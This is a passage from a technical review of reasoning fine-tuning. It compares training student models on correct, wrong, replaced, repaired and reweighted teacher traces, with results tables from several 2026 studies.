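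Yu and colleagues took their correct and wrong traces from the same set of problems and found no such gap in other subjects. They trained for three passes instead of 20, but the gap in the other experiment was already large after five, so the gap more likely comes from something particular to the wrong traces from OpenMathReasoning.

### When correct traces carry over

Training on correct mathematics traces can greatly improve a model's performance in other subjects. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 verified long traces from a larger model, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 61.8% to 74.4%. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 55.2% to 69.5%, and InternLM2.5-20B-Base from 34.3% to 61.5%. In testing, they instructed the models to give only the letter of their choice as the final answer, which reduces the risk of unreadable answers. With only about 2,560 correct traces, fewer than Tian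 and colleagues used, the 14B model still reached 73.6%. Filtering out incorrect traces evidently doesn't prevent a model from improving in other subjects.

Ren and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the questions the same. The table gives Qwen3-14B-Base's scores on programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (IFEval).

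| Training data | Programming | Science | General knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Verified long traces | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| The same traces, final summary only | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Short human-written solutions | 20.4% | 38.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |

The human-written solutions lowered all four scores. Ren and colleagues call them low-quality data because some skip steps, and they conclude that such data can make SFT look as if it doesn't generalise. The wrong traces from Qwen3-8B, which helped, had a different defect. They were long and complete but had wrong answers, whereas a short human solution with missing steps usually has the right answer, so a correctness filter would keep it. Both findings are compatible with the view that, in other subjects, the form of the reasoning matters more than the final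 answer.

The same team also trained the 14B student on 20,480 programming traces from OpenThoughts3, which they had screened for length and completeness but not, as far as they describe, for correct answers. This student did better than the mathematics student on programming (66.9% against 55.1%) and worse on AIME 2024 (60.3% against 66.0%). The two scored within a point of each other on science and general knowledge, which neither was trained on. A developer whose filter removes many programming traces should therefore expect to lose mainly programming ability. The two students had different teachers as well as different subjects, so the comparison can't show what checking the programming traces for correct answers would have added.

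The timing of a test can also distort comparisons between filtered and unfiltered data. Averaged over three training runs, the 14B student's MMLU-Pro score fell from 61.8% to 40.8% after 20 updates, then recovered to 69.5% after 40 and passed 74% by the end. The science score fell from 41.8% to 29.3% and took longer to recover, passing its starting level between 40 and 80 updates. At the low point, the student's answers to MMLU-Pro questions averaged about 27,000 tokens, because it had learned to write at length before it had learned to reason usefully. Filtering leaves fewer updates for the same number of passes over the data, so in a short training run the filtered student could still be near its low point when the unfiltered student has moved past it.

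Longer training didn't cause the losses expected from overfitting. With 16 passes and a learning rate that fell over time, most scores held steady or kept improving. Scores fell broadly only when the team doubled the learning rate and held it constant. Tian and colleagues also let the learning rate fall, from the same peak as in the 16-pass schedule, but they repeated a much smaller dataset 20 times, so overfitting remains possible in their case.

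Weaker students again benefited less. The 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and the 4B and 8B models improved less than the 14B one.

### Losses from another model's style

Fine-tuning can lower a model's scores in other subjects for reasons unrelated to whether the training answers are correct. In experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' replies to Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, and tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most of the fine-tuned models kept their scores on instruction following and on MMLU, where they answered with a single token. Some did much worse on mathematics problems that need long reasoning, and their losses were larger on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the Alpaca data made no difference.

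Imitating a weaker teacher cannot fully explain the losses, since Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The losses also did not closely follow how surprising the teacher's text was to the student. Lists of three-digit numbers were more surprising than the chat replies but did much less harm. General damage to the model's parameters was also unlikely, because when the training examples carried a label for the teacher's style or the student's own, the student got worse only under the teacher's label.

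The researchers concluded that the training had pushed students into a style of reasoning they were bad at using. For example, Qwen models normally set out mathematics with LaTeX and headings, but they stopped doing so after training on replies from an 8B Llama model. A little further training on the student's own earlier chat replies usually restored most of the lost performance, even though those replies were unrelated to the tests. Reinforcement learning restored it less reliably.

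Filtering for correctness does not prevent this kind of loss, because the traces that pass are in the teacher's style just like the ones that fail. The experiments differ from reasoning SFT in that the training texts were mostly short chat replies and the students already had a practised style of their own. A base model has less of an established style to lose. But the results suggest a check for developers who fine-tune a finished model on another model's traces. If scores in other subjects fall, they can train the model briefly on its own earlier answers to see whether the ability is still there before they blame the filter.

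## Replacing wrong responses with verified ones

A correctness filter does the most damage when it removes a problem from the data entirely. A developer can avoid this by replacing the wrong response with a verified correct one. In principle, *replacement* gives the student sound reasoning while keeping hard problems, long traces and whole subjects in the data, but the result depends on how the developer obtains the correct response, especially on whether the teacher is given the answer when writing it.

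### One problem, four replacements

*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy question in which the student must choose the perimeter of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 2 from two options, (a) 6 and (b) 10. The teacher multiplies the sides and answers (a). The developer can then build a new training example in four ways.

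| Method | What the teacher sees | New training example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample again | The question | Two sides of 3 make 6 and two sides of 2 make 4, so the perimeter is 10. Answer: b |
| Explain the answer | The question and the correct option | Each length occurs twice, so the perimeter is 2(3 + 2) = 10. Answer: b |
| Correct the attempt | The question, the wrong attempt and the correct option | The perimeter is 3 × 2 = 6. But that is the area. Adding all four sides gives 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 10. Answer: b |
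| Swap the answer | Nothing, because a program makes the change | The perimeter is 3 × 2 = 6. Answer: b |

All four examples pass an answer check. The first two are almost identical because a one-line problem is too short for knowing the answer to change the reasoning. Swapping the answer takes no effort, but it produces reasoning that contradicts its own conclusion. In the ten-example experiment by Yang and colleagues, this did far more harm than a plain wrong answer.

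### The cost of sampling again

Suppose the teacher's attempts at a problem are independent and each passes with probability $\rho$. Let $E$ be the expected number of attempts until one passes. The developer always pays for the first attempt, and with probability $1-\rho$ it fails and the search starts over, so

$$E = 1 + (1-\rho)E, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E = \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

At a pass rate of 0.05, getting one correct trace takes 20 attempts on average. The next table applies the formula to the three problems from the earlier worked example, whose traces are 2,000, 6,000 and 20,000 tokens long.

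| Pass rate | Average attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 12,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 59 | 400,000 |

The hardest problem uses 97% of the tokens, so estimating token use from the average pass rate gives too low a figure. The average pass rate here is 48%, which suggests about two attempts per problem, but the actual average is 7.7 attempts.

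In return, the problems keep their original weights. If the developer stops at one correct trace per problem, each of the three problems supplies a third of the data, whereas the hardest supplied 3% under the ordinary filter.

Resampling cannot recover a problem that the teacher never solves, and real datasets contain many that it almost never solves. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues drew up to 128 traces for each of 17,391 mathematics problems and kept one correct trace where they found any. Qwen3-14B solved 15,607 problems (90%), and a version of the 7B student already trained with reinforcement learning solved 14,512 (83%). During that training, the student had made eight attempts at each problem and solved about 10,000 of them at least once. Sixteen times as many attempts thus recovered roughly 4,500 more problems and still left about 2,900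 without a correct trace. A problem with a 5% pass rate has only a 0.1% chance of yielding no correct trace in 128 attempts, and one with a 1% pass rate has a 28% chance. Most of the 2,900 must therefore have pass rates around 1% or lower, or faulty reference answers.

Each retry also adds another chance for the answer check to make a mistake. If a check accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 10.4% of right ones, about 17% of the traces it accepts at a 5% pass rate are wrong. If the teacher cannot solve the problem, 128 attempts still have a 72% chance of producing a trace that this check accepts, assuming its errors are independent. Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness even with a perfect check, because a teacher that guesses among ten options needs only ten attempts on average to get the right letter.

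Adding the recovered problems did not clearly help students in Hou and colleagues' experiments. A student trained on one correct trace for each of the 10,000 or so problems solved during reinforcement learning did about as well in mathematics as a student trained on the larger set, and better on tests of general reasoning. Hou and colleagues suggest that learning from problems the model could not solve may hurt its performance elsewhere. Tong and colleagues had found that weaker students gained several points in mathematics from extra data on hard problems, but they supplied many correct solutions per problem instead of one.

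The general-reasoning score is an average over 12 tests. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the student trained on one Qwen3-14B trace per problem scored 1.1%, far below chance. As in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, some of the differences in scores probably reflect whether the scorer could extract the answer.

### Ten thousand wrong traces replaced

The same team tested replacement directly. To compare SFT with reinforcement learning on equal terms, they built an SFT dataset that matched reinforcement learning's counts of correct and wrong traces for each problem. It had 39,623 correct traces and 98,641 wrong ones. They then replaced about 10,000 of the wrong traces with new correct ones written by the reinforcement-trained model.

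| Model | Average over 12 general-reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 33.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 43.8 |
| After SFT on all the traces | 43.7 |
| After SFT with about 10,000 wrong traces replaced | 43.4 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the wrong traces did no more harm than additional correct ones would have. The 0.3-point difference is well within the margin of error, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and the team trained one student per condition.

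The test was also mild, replacing only a tenth of the wrong traces and raising the share of correct traces from 29% to 36%. If each replacement had the same effect, replacing all the wrong traces would multiply both the difference and its uncertainty by ten, bringing the uncertainty to about six points. The result therefore doesn't rule out a sizeable gain or loss from full replacement. The team reports only general-reasoning scores, so the comparison provides no evidence about mathematics, where verified steps seem most likely to matter.

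A second check supports the researchers' explanation for why the replacements made so little difference. They drew 10,000 wrong traces at random from each of their two main datasets and had two language models rate the steps before the final answer as correct, mostly correct, partly correct, incorrect or unclear. Qwen3-32B rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of the traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 82%. The researchers read 200 of each model's ratings and disagreed with 3 of Qwen3's and 15 of Qwen2.5's. If nine in ten wrong traces contain mostly sound steps, replacing one changes only a small part of the student model's training data. Some of those traces may also have had right answers that the answer check rejected, but the researchers did not examine this.

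The source of the traces mattered much more than replacing the wrong ones. When the team built the full-size dataset from Qwen3-14B's traces instead of the reinforcement-trained student's, with the same numbers of correct and wrong traces, the average fell from 43.7 to 36.7. Developers who replace a student's failures often take the correct versions from a stronger model. This result suggests that doing so can lower performance more than the wrong answers did, at least outside mathematics.

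### Explaining a known answer

When repeated sampling fails, a developer can show the teacher the correct answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it, as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR. The resulting traces all end in the right answer, so they pass the filter.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning on such traces. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same mathematics problems under two prompts. The *answer-blind* prompt contained only the problem, while the *answer-conditioned* prompt also contained the answer and asked for a trace that arrives at it. The researchers sampled two traces per problem under each prompt, kept the first correct one, and used only the 935 problems for which both prompts produced a correct trace. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, with identical settings. The two sets had the same problems, teacher, answer check and number of examples.

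| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-conditioned traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science and mathematics) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the gap on MATH-500 was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in every run. The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training. Training on its own blind traces left that score unchanged, while training on its answer-conditioned traces lowered it considerably. The two students scored the same on the easiest MATH-500 problems but differed by 21 points on the fourth of five difficulty levels. The pattern was similar for code, with reference programs as the known answers. The student trained on answer-conditioned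 traces passed 58.8% of MBPP+ problems, and the student trained on blind traces passed 68.3%, although every program in the training data had passed its tests.

The answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which was an obvious possible explanation for the loss. To test it, the researchers cut each blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and kept the correct answer at the end. The student trained on these shortened traces scored 95.0%, so length could not explain the loss.

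Lee and colleagues then kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction, to separate the effect of showing the model the answer from the effect of asking it to argue towards that answer.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 | Loss against blind traces |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive the answer first, then state it | 90.7% | 4.3 |
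| Neutral prompt labelled "final check" | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral prompt labelled "out-of-band" | 94.3% | 0.7 |

Seeing the answer accounted for about one point of the drop, and the request to rationalise accounted for the other fifteen or so. A developer who must show the answer can therefore avoid most of the drop by rewording the prompt.

When asked to justify a known answer, the teacher tended to state it early. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces, compared with 26.6% of the blind ones. The researchers split the 935 answer-conditioned traces by this property. The student trained on the 438 early-answer traces scored 64.2%, and the one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. To check whether differences between the problems caused this gap, the researchers also trained students on the blind traces for the same two groups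 of problems. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems did not explain the gap.

In a further test, the team deleted one line in each early-answer trace, the line where the answer first appeared. This removed about 1.4% of a typical 20,000-character trace and raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%, recovering 83% of the drop in score.

The explanation is that a student facing a new question does not know the answer, so it cannot follow a pattern of reasoning that depends on it. The blind traces are samples from $P(c \mid q)$, the teacher's distribution over reasoning $c$ given only the question $q$, while the answer-conditioned ones are samples from $P(c \mid q, a)$, where $a$ is the answer. Lee and colleagues observed the mismatch in the students' output. The student trained on the shorter, answer-conditioned traces wrote longer ones at test time, named its answer early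 more often (48.7% of its traces against 36.5%) and never reached an answer on 7.4% of the problems, against 0.4% for the other student. Even on problems where both students finished, it scored 9.5 points lower.

Among eight reasoning models that each trained on their own traces, the loss ranged from 1.2 points for a DeepSeek-distilled Llama model to 29.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. It correlated strongly (0.96) with how much more often the model named the answer early when it could see it. A developer can measure this increase on a small sample of traces before training, although eight models are too few to pin down the relationship. Students trained on another model's traces also lost accuracy. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points with traces from an Nvidia Llama model and 10.2 with traces from GLM-Z1-9B. When Qwen3-8B's traces trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average loss was 6.9 points, but three runs gave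 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so that estimate is very rough.

The two students scored about the same on two multiple-choice tests. The answer-conditioned student scored 54.0% on a sample of MMLU and 40.2% on GPQA, and the other scored 54.8% and 37.6%. The researchers conclude that the harm is limited to tasks that need a derivation. But both students had trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that the damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions. The experiment didn't test whether answer-conditioned responses to such questions would be safe training data. In the medical audit by Jiang and colleagues, which used multiple-choice questions, the few traces that the teacher wrote with the answer in view accounted for an outsized share of the rise in faulty steps.

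### Continuing the wrong attempt

Instead of starting afresh, the teacher can pick up its own failed attempt and continue to the right answer. Goncharov and colleagues compared this with the alternatives on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. They trained on about 9,600 questions and tested on the rest. The teachers were two DeepSeek V4 models, the students had 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the team generated the training data in five ways:

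- *Direct*: the teacher answers without help, and the developer keeps every trace, right or wrong.
- *Correct only*: the same traces after a correctness filter.
- *Explained*: the teacher sees the correct option for every question and writes an explanation.
- *Direct with explained*: the explanations replace only the wrong traces.
- *Corrected*: the teacher sees its wrong attempt and the correct option, and continues the reasoning to that option.

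The prompts for the last three instruct the teacher to hide that it was given the answer. The explanation prompt also calls for natural uncertainty and self-correction, as if the teacher were solving the question from scratch. This imitates an honest attempt, but the student still learns from reasoning that the teacher generated with access to the answer.

Explaining every answer lowered the students' scores, while replacing only the wrong traces raised them somewhat with either method. This supports the suspicion that training directly on explained answers can hurt students on multiple-choice questions. The team then used corrected traces for the rest of its work. The next table gives the students' accuracy in the two conditions the team compared in most detail, with two limits on reasoning length at test time.

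| Student | Direct, 4,096 tokens | Corrected, 4,096 tokens | Direct, 2,048 tokens | Corrected, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 46.09% | 47.80% | 45.55% | 47.26% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51.45% | 50.87% | 50.37% | 49.42% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 57.27% | 58.81% | 62.43% | 61.26% |
| Average | 51.61% | 52.49% | 52.78% | 52.65% |

Correction gained 0.9 points on average at the longer limit and lost 0.1 at the shorter one. Only LLaMA gained at both. Each score comes from a single run. Where the team repeated its other methods with three random seeds, the 95% intervals for a single student were about ±2 to ±4.5 points. The longer-limit figure for Phi-4-Mini is especially unreliable because the student trained on direct traces gave unreadable answers to 187 of the test questions.

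To save memory, the team cut every trace after 8,192 characters, which may have hidden a real benefit of the corrections, since they come at the end of a trace. About a fifth of the corrected set was over the limit, and failed attempts were probably over-represented among these traces because they are usually longer. For those questions, the student would train on wrong reasoning, cut off before the correction, followed by the right letter, as in the swapped-answer example from the toy problem.

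A much simpler change helped more. When the team drew traces at random and added 256 examples containing only the correct letter to every 1,024 traces, the average rose to 55.1%. The two setups differed in other ways, including the number of training rounds, but the comparison suggests that correcting traces had a relatively small effect.

#### Joining wrong and right attempts

In both the explained and the corrected versions, the teacher is given the answer its reasoning has to reach. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* describes TrajFusion, a method that avoids this. The developers sample 16 traces per problem from the teacher without showing it the answer, and a program joins one or more wrong traces to a correct one, with a stock phrase of reflection in between. For the rectangle, the student would read the multiplication that gives 6, a sentence of doubt, and then a separate, complete solution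 that gives 10.

The number of wrong attempts to include depends on how often and how variously the teacher fails. With error rate $r$, number of distinct wrong answers $u$, sensitivity $\alpha$ and upper limit $k_{\max}$, it is

$$k = \min(k_{\max},\ \alpha\, r\, u),$$

taken as a whole number. If 12 of the 16 traces are wrong, with three different answers between them, and $\alpha$ is 1, then $r\,u = 0.75 \times 3 = 2.25$ and the example includes two wrong attempts. If the teacher never fails, $k$ is zero and the example is an ordinary correct trace.

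The control student trained on the same problems and correct traces, but without the failed attempts. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Student | Problems | Correct traces only | Wrong attempts joined to correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2% | 52.3% |

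The gains are consistent, and larger for the weaker student and the smaller dataset. The joined examples are longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra text. Using varied wrong answers also helped. With the same number of wrong attempts per example, accuracy on MATH was 43.2% when the attempts had different wrong answers, compared with 40.7% when they repeated the most common one. The method also worked on much longer traces, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 36.7% to 40.8% on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

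This is evidence against deleting wrong traces, but it does not show that replacing them is better than keeping them as separate examples, because the team did not train a student with the wrong traces kept separate. The method also drops any problem with no correct trace among the 16, so it does not improve coverage. The student learns to write the mistake as well as the recovery.

#### Continuing from the last sound step

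Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, use the student's failures, rather than the teacher's, to choose how to prompt the teacher. They sample the student several times on each problem and sort the problems it fails by error rate and by the share of errors that give the same wrong answer. If at least 60% of attempts fail and at least 80% of the failures agree, the student is stuck on one misconception, and they ask the teacher for several different ways to correct it. If at least 60% fail but the wrong answers vary more, they ask for a complete, structured solution. If fewer than 60% fail, they ask for a minimal repair.

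In each case the teacher reads the problem and one of the student's failed traces, finds the first wrong step, keeps everything before it and continues from there. A program discards any continuation whose final answer is wrong. In the rectangle example the first step is wrong, so the teacher starts over. If the student had first written that the rectangle has two sides of 3 and two of 2, and only then multiplied, the teacher would keep the sentence about the sides.

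Several candidates usually pass, and the method picks the one that the student would find easiest to write itself. The score of a continuation is

$$\frac{\log P_1 + \log P_2 + \dots + \log P_n}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the first eight sentences after the mistake and $P_j$ is the probability that the student gives to the $j$-th of them, after reading the problem, the kept steps and the earlier tokens. A candidate whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one at 0.5 scores −0.69. The researchers look only at those first sentences because later text follows from a corrected context and is easy to predict for any candidate, which would blur the comparison.

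In nine of every ten training examples, the failed attempt is part of the prompt and the student learns to write only the diagnosis, the kept steps and the correction, so it isn't directly trained to make the mistake, as it is with joined attempts. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B both reached higher average accuracy over five mathematics tests than with any of the alternatives Zhu and colleagues tried. But the method leaves out every problem that the student always solves, so the gain combines the effects of better corrections and a different choice of problems.

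#### Repairing the student's drafts against documents

ReDiST, a method from *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), gives the teacher the answer and still gets good results. It was built for questions that require combining facts from several supplied documents. The student, Qwen3-8B, writes four drafts per question. The teacher, a larger model, revises a correct draft without seeing the answer, and repairs a failed draft with the answer in view, checking each step against the documents. A frozen copy of the student then tries to answer the question from each candidate, and the method keeps the candidate that gives the highest probability to the right answer. If no candidate for a failed question passes, the student trains on the answer alone.

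The table shows the percentage of exact answers after training on MuSiQue, a set of such questions, and testing on MuSiQue and two other sets.

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers without reasoning | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's own drafts, best ones selected | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| Explained answers in the style of STaR | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
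| Full ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |
| ReDiST without repair of failed drafts | 57.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| ReDiST without showing the draft to the larger model | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |

Repair raises accuracy by about six points on each of the two unfamiliar tests and by almost nothing on the training task. The version without repair kept the same questions, so the gain comes from better traces, not better coverage. With 1,000 questions per test, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so the six-point gains are probably real.

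The last row suggests how this fits with the losses Lee and colleagues found. When the larger model wrote a new trace without the student's draft, the 2Wiki score fell by 20 points, to below that of the untrained model. On failed questions, such a trace explains a known answer. When given the draft, the larger model had to work from an attempt made without the answer, and the documents limited what it could assert. The comparison is confounded because the variant without drafts also rewrote responses that were already correct, and a change of style there could account for part of the loss.

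The repair success rate was a poor guide to how well the resulting students performed. Two repair models had similar success rates, 61.8% and 62.2%, but their students scored 68.6 and 62.4 on 2Wiki.

### Replacement against deletion and against keeping the trace

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of replacement with deletion. They trained one student on only the correct traces from blind sampling, which are what a filter would leave. They trained a second student on those traces plus explained answers for the problems that blind sampling had failed to solve, as STaR does.

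| Student | Share of explained answers in the larger set | Deletion only | Deletion plus explained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6% | 92.2% | 90.7% |

The explained answers restored lost problems but still lowered the scores. The losses were smaller than in the main experiment, and the researchers suggest that the restored problems partly made up for the bad reasoning. The same step had helped GPT-J in the original STaR experiments. The difference is most likely due to the student's starting level. GPT-J could barely reason, so almost any worked example taught it something. A model that already solves 95% of MATH-500 has little to gain from more problems and can lose its habit of deriving answers.

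Correct traces that the teacher wrote without seeing the answer carry no such risk, so the remaining question is how much sampling they take. Twenty attempts at a problem with a 5% pass rate yield one correct trace on average, while twenty attempts spread over new problems with a 50% pass rate yield ten. If new problems are plentiful, deleting wrong responses and sampling new problems takes fewer attempts to reach a given dataset size. Experiments by Yu and colleagues also suggest that the number of distinct problems is not critical. Retrying hard problems makes sense when the student needs to learn them and the developer can collect many correct traces for each.

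Repeating the correct traces is a poor substitute for keeping the full set. Hou and colleagues trained one student for three passes on the 39,623 correct traces and another for one pass on all 138,264, most of which were wrong. The first student got nearly as much training but scored lower on general reasoning.

Replacing wrong traces has the biggest advantage over leaving them in when their reasoning is poor. In the experiments by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, unfiltered traces from the weakest teacher lowered its student's score and correct ones raised it, so each replacement there removes a source of harm. When a capable teacher's failed traces are mostly sound, as in the sample that Hou's team graded, a replacement takes several attempts and changes very little. ReDiST's repairs are the exception, and they helped on tasks where the student could check its steps against a text.

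Replacing responses also depends on a correct answer key. If the reference answer is wrong, deleting a good trace loses one example, but replacing it with an explanation or a correction is worse, because the teacher then has to argue for the wrong answer. If the key for the rectangle question listed 6, the developer would throw away a correct addition and train the student on a justification for multiplying the sides. In the mathematics data of Tian and colleagues, a labelling model attributed more than half of the traces marked wrong to errors in the reference answer. If those labels are even roughly right, a developer who replaced all the marked traces with explanations of the reference answers would have put more errors into the data than the filter was meant to remove.

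## Giving wrong-answer traces less weight or negative weight

A developer who can't replace wrong responses can keep them and change how strongly the student learns from them. Filtering gives each trace a weight of 1 in the training loss if it is kept and 0 if it is deleted. Researchers have also tried weights that change during training, separate weights for each step of a trace, and negative weights, which train the student to avoid a trace.

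### Keeping, deleting and penalising in one formula

In their survey of reasoning SFT, Yu and colleagues write many of these methods as a single loss with one weight for each trace and one for each token. With trace weights alone, training on traces $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for problem $x$ moves the student's parameters in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

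where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction that raises the log-probability of trace $y_i$ fastest. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the trace passes the answer check and 0 if it fails. Unfiltered SFT sets every $w_i$ to 1, and filtered SFT sets $w_i = c_i$. Reinforcement learning usually sets $w_i = c_i - b$, a reward minus a *baseline* $b$, such as the average reward of the sampled traces.

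Suppose a student model is asked for the perimeter of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 2, and can write only four traces. Trace A adds the four sides and gets 10. B doubles the sum of 3 and 2 and also gets 10. C multiplies the sides and gets 6. D doubles the sum but makes an arithmetic error and gets 12. The teacher has written each trace once. If the student has one adjustable score per trace, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$, training changes the score of trace $j$ in proportion to $\frac{1}{4}(w_j - p_j\sum_i w_i)$, where $w_j$ is the weight given to trace $j$.

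| Trace | Student's probability | All weights 1 | Filter (1, 1, 0, 0) | Reward minus average (½, ½, −½, −½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.4 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.125 |
| B, right | 0.1 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.125 |
| C, wrong | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.125 |
| D, wrong | 0.2 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.125 |

Unfiltered training moves every trace's probability towards 25%, which makes the wrong trace D more likely. The filter gives both wrong traces zero weight, but they still become less likely because the probabilities must add up to one. Its updates shrink to zero as A and B approach 50% each. With the negative weights in the last column, the updates never shrink to zero, and the wrong traces' log-probabilities fall without limit.

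The last column equals the filter's column minus half the unfiltered column, and in general

$$\sum_i (c_i - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i) = \sum_i c_i\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i) - b\sum_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

If the student wrote the traces, the last sum is zero on average, so a baseline only reduces noise. If a teacher wrote them, the sum is the direction of ordinary SFT, and subtracting it pushes the student away from the teacher's behaviour as a whole. An average baseline also gives every trace a weight of zero when all the traces for a problem are right or all are wrong, so the student learns nothing from the hardest problems, as with the rules that keep only mixed outcomes.

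### Advantage and correctness

Justin Chiu's blog post *SFT is bad RL* responds to the finding that students can learn from wrong examples. Chiu argues that correctness is the wrong thing to ask about, and that a trace's *advantage* matters instead, meaning how much better it is than what the student would achieve by itself. The expected reward of the student can be rewritten as an average over the teacher's traces:

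$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p_T(y)}\,r(y)\right].$$

Chiu interprets SFT as similar to this objective with every reward set to 1, which makes little sense when a program can show that some rewards are 0. Chiu proposes using the real rewards, subtracting a baseline, and mixing the teacher's traces with the student's own attempts. The student would then imitate flawed traces only until it outperforms them.

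The argument works only with graded rewards. If a wrong trace earns 0 and the baseline is the student's pass rate, the trace's advantage can never be positive, so this rule would never train the student to imitate it. With partial credit, the advantage can be positive: a program that passes 6 of 10 unit tests has an advantage of +0.4 for a student that averages 2 passes and −0.3 for one that averages 9.

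Chiu also drops the ratio $\pi_\theta/p_T$ as a minor detail, but dropping it has a large effect for long traces. If the student gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% lower than the teacher does, the ratio is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The exact objective would give such a trace almost no weight, while SFT trains on it at full weight. Chiu's post contains no experiments.

### Weighting traces by learning progress

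Tian and colleagues, who found that wrong mathematics traces helped their students in other subjects, wanted to train on right and wrong traces together without losing accuracy in mathematics. Their method, GLOW (gain-based loss weighting), works as follows:

1. In the first pass through the data, every trace has a weight of 1.
2. After each later pass $t$, the method records how far the loss on trace $i$ has dropped, $\Delta_i = \ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)}$.
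3. It sets the weight to $w_i = \alpha\,(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta_i))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, a trace whose loss did not change gets a weight of 0.5. A loss drop of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.35, and a drop of 0.2 gives 0.08. Training therefore gives less weight to traces the student is learning quickly and more to those it is learning slowly.

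The rule doesn't use the answer check to set weights, but it tends to give wrong traces more weight because the student learns them more slowly. Early in training, the most strongly upweighted example in each step was wrong 75% to 80% of the time, and this share later fell toward one half.

Tian and colleagues argue that when the loss on a trace drops only a little, its gradient points in a different direction from the average update, so giving the trace more weight teaches the student something it is neglecting. But the loss on a garbled trace may also drop slowly. Yu and colleagues' survey describes the same ambiguity in weighting tokens, since a high loss can mean a hard reasoning step or noise.

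The table gives the gain in percentage points over training on the same mixture without weights, averaged over the five students.

| Training data | Mathematics tests | General reasoning tests | Planning and medicine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics traces | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| MMLU traces | +3.7 | +1.6 | +2.0 |

All five student models improved in every group of tests, though the gains were small and each model was trained once. The 40-question AMC test accounts for 40% to 46% of the gain in mathematics.

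The evidence for GLOW over filtering is stronger with mathematics data than with MMLU data. With mathematics data, all five GLOW students scored higher in mathematics than students trained only on correct traces, by 2.1 points on average, and kept the large gains in general reasoning. With MMLU data, three of the five scored lower on general reasoning than students trained only on correct traces. The GLOW students also had twice as many training examples.

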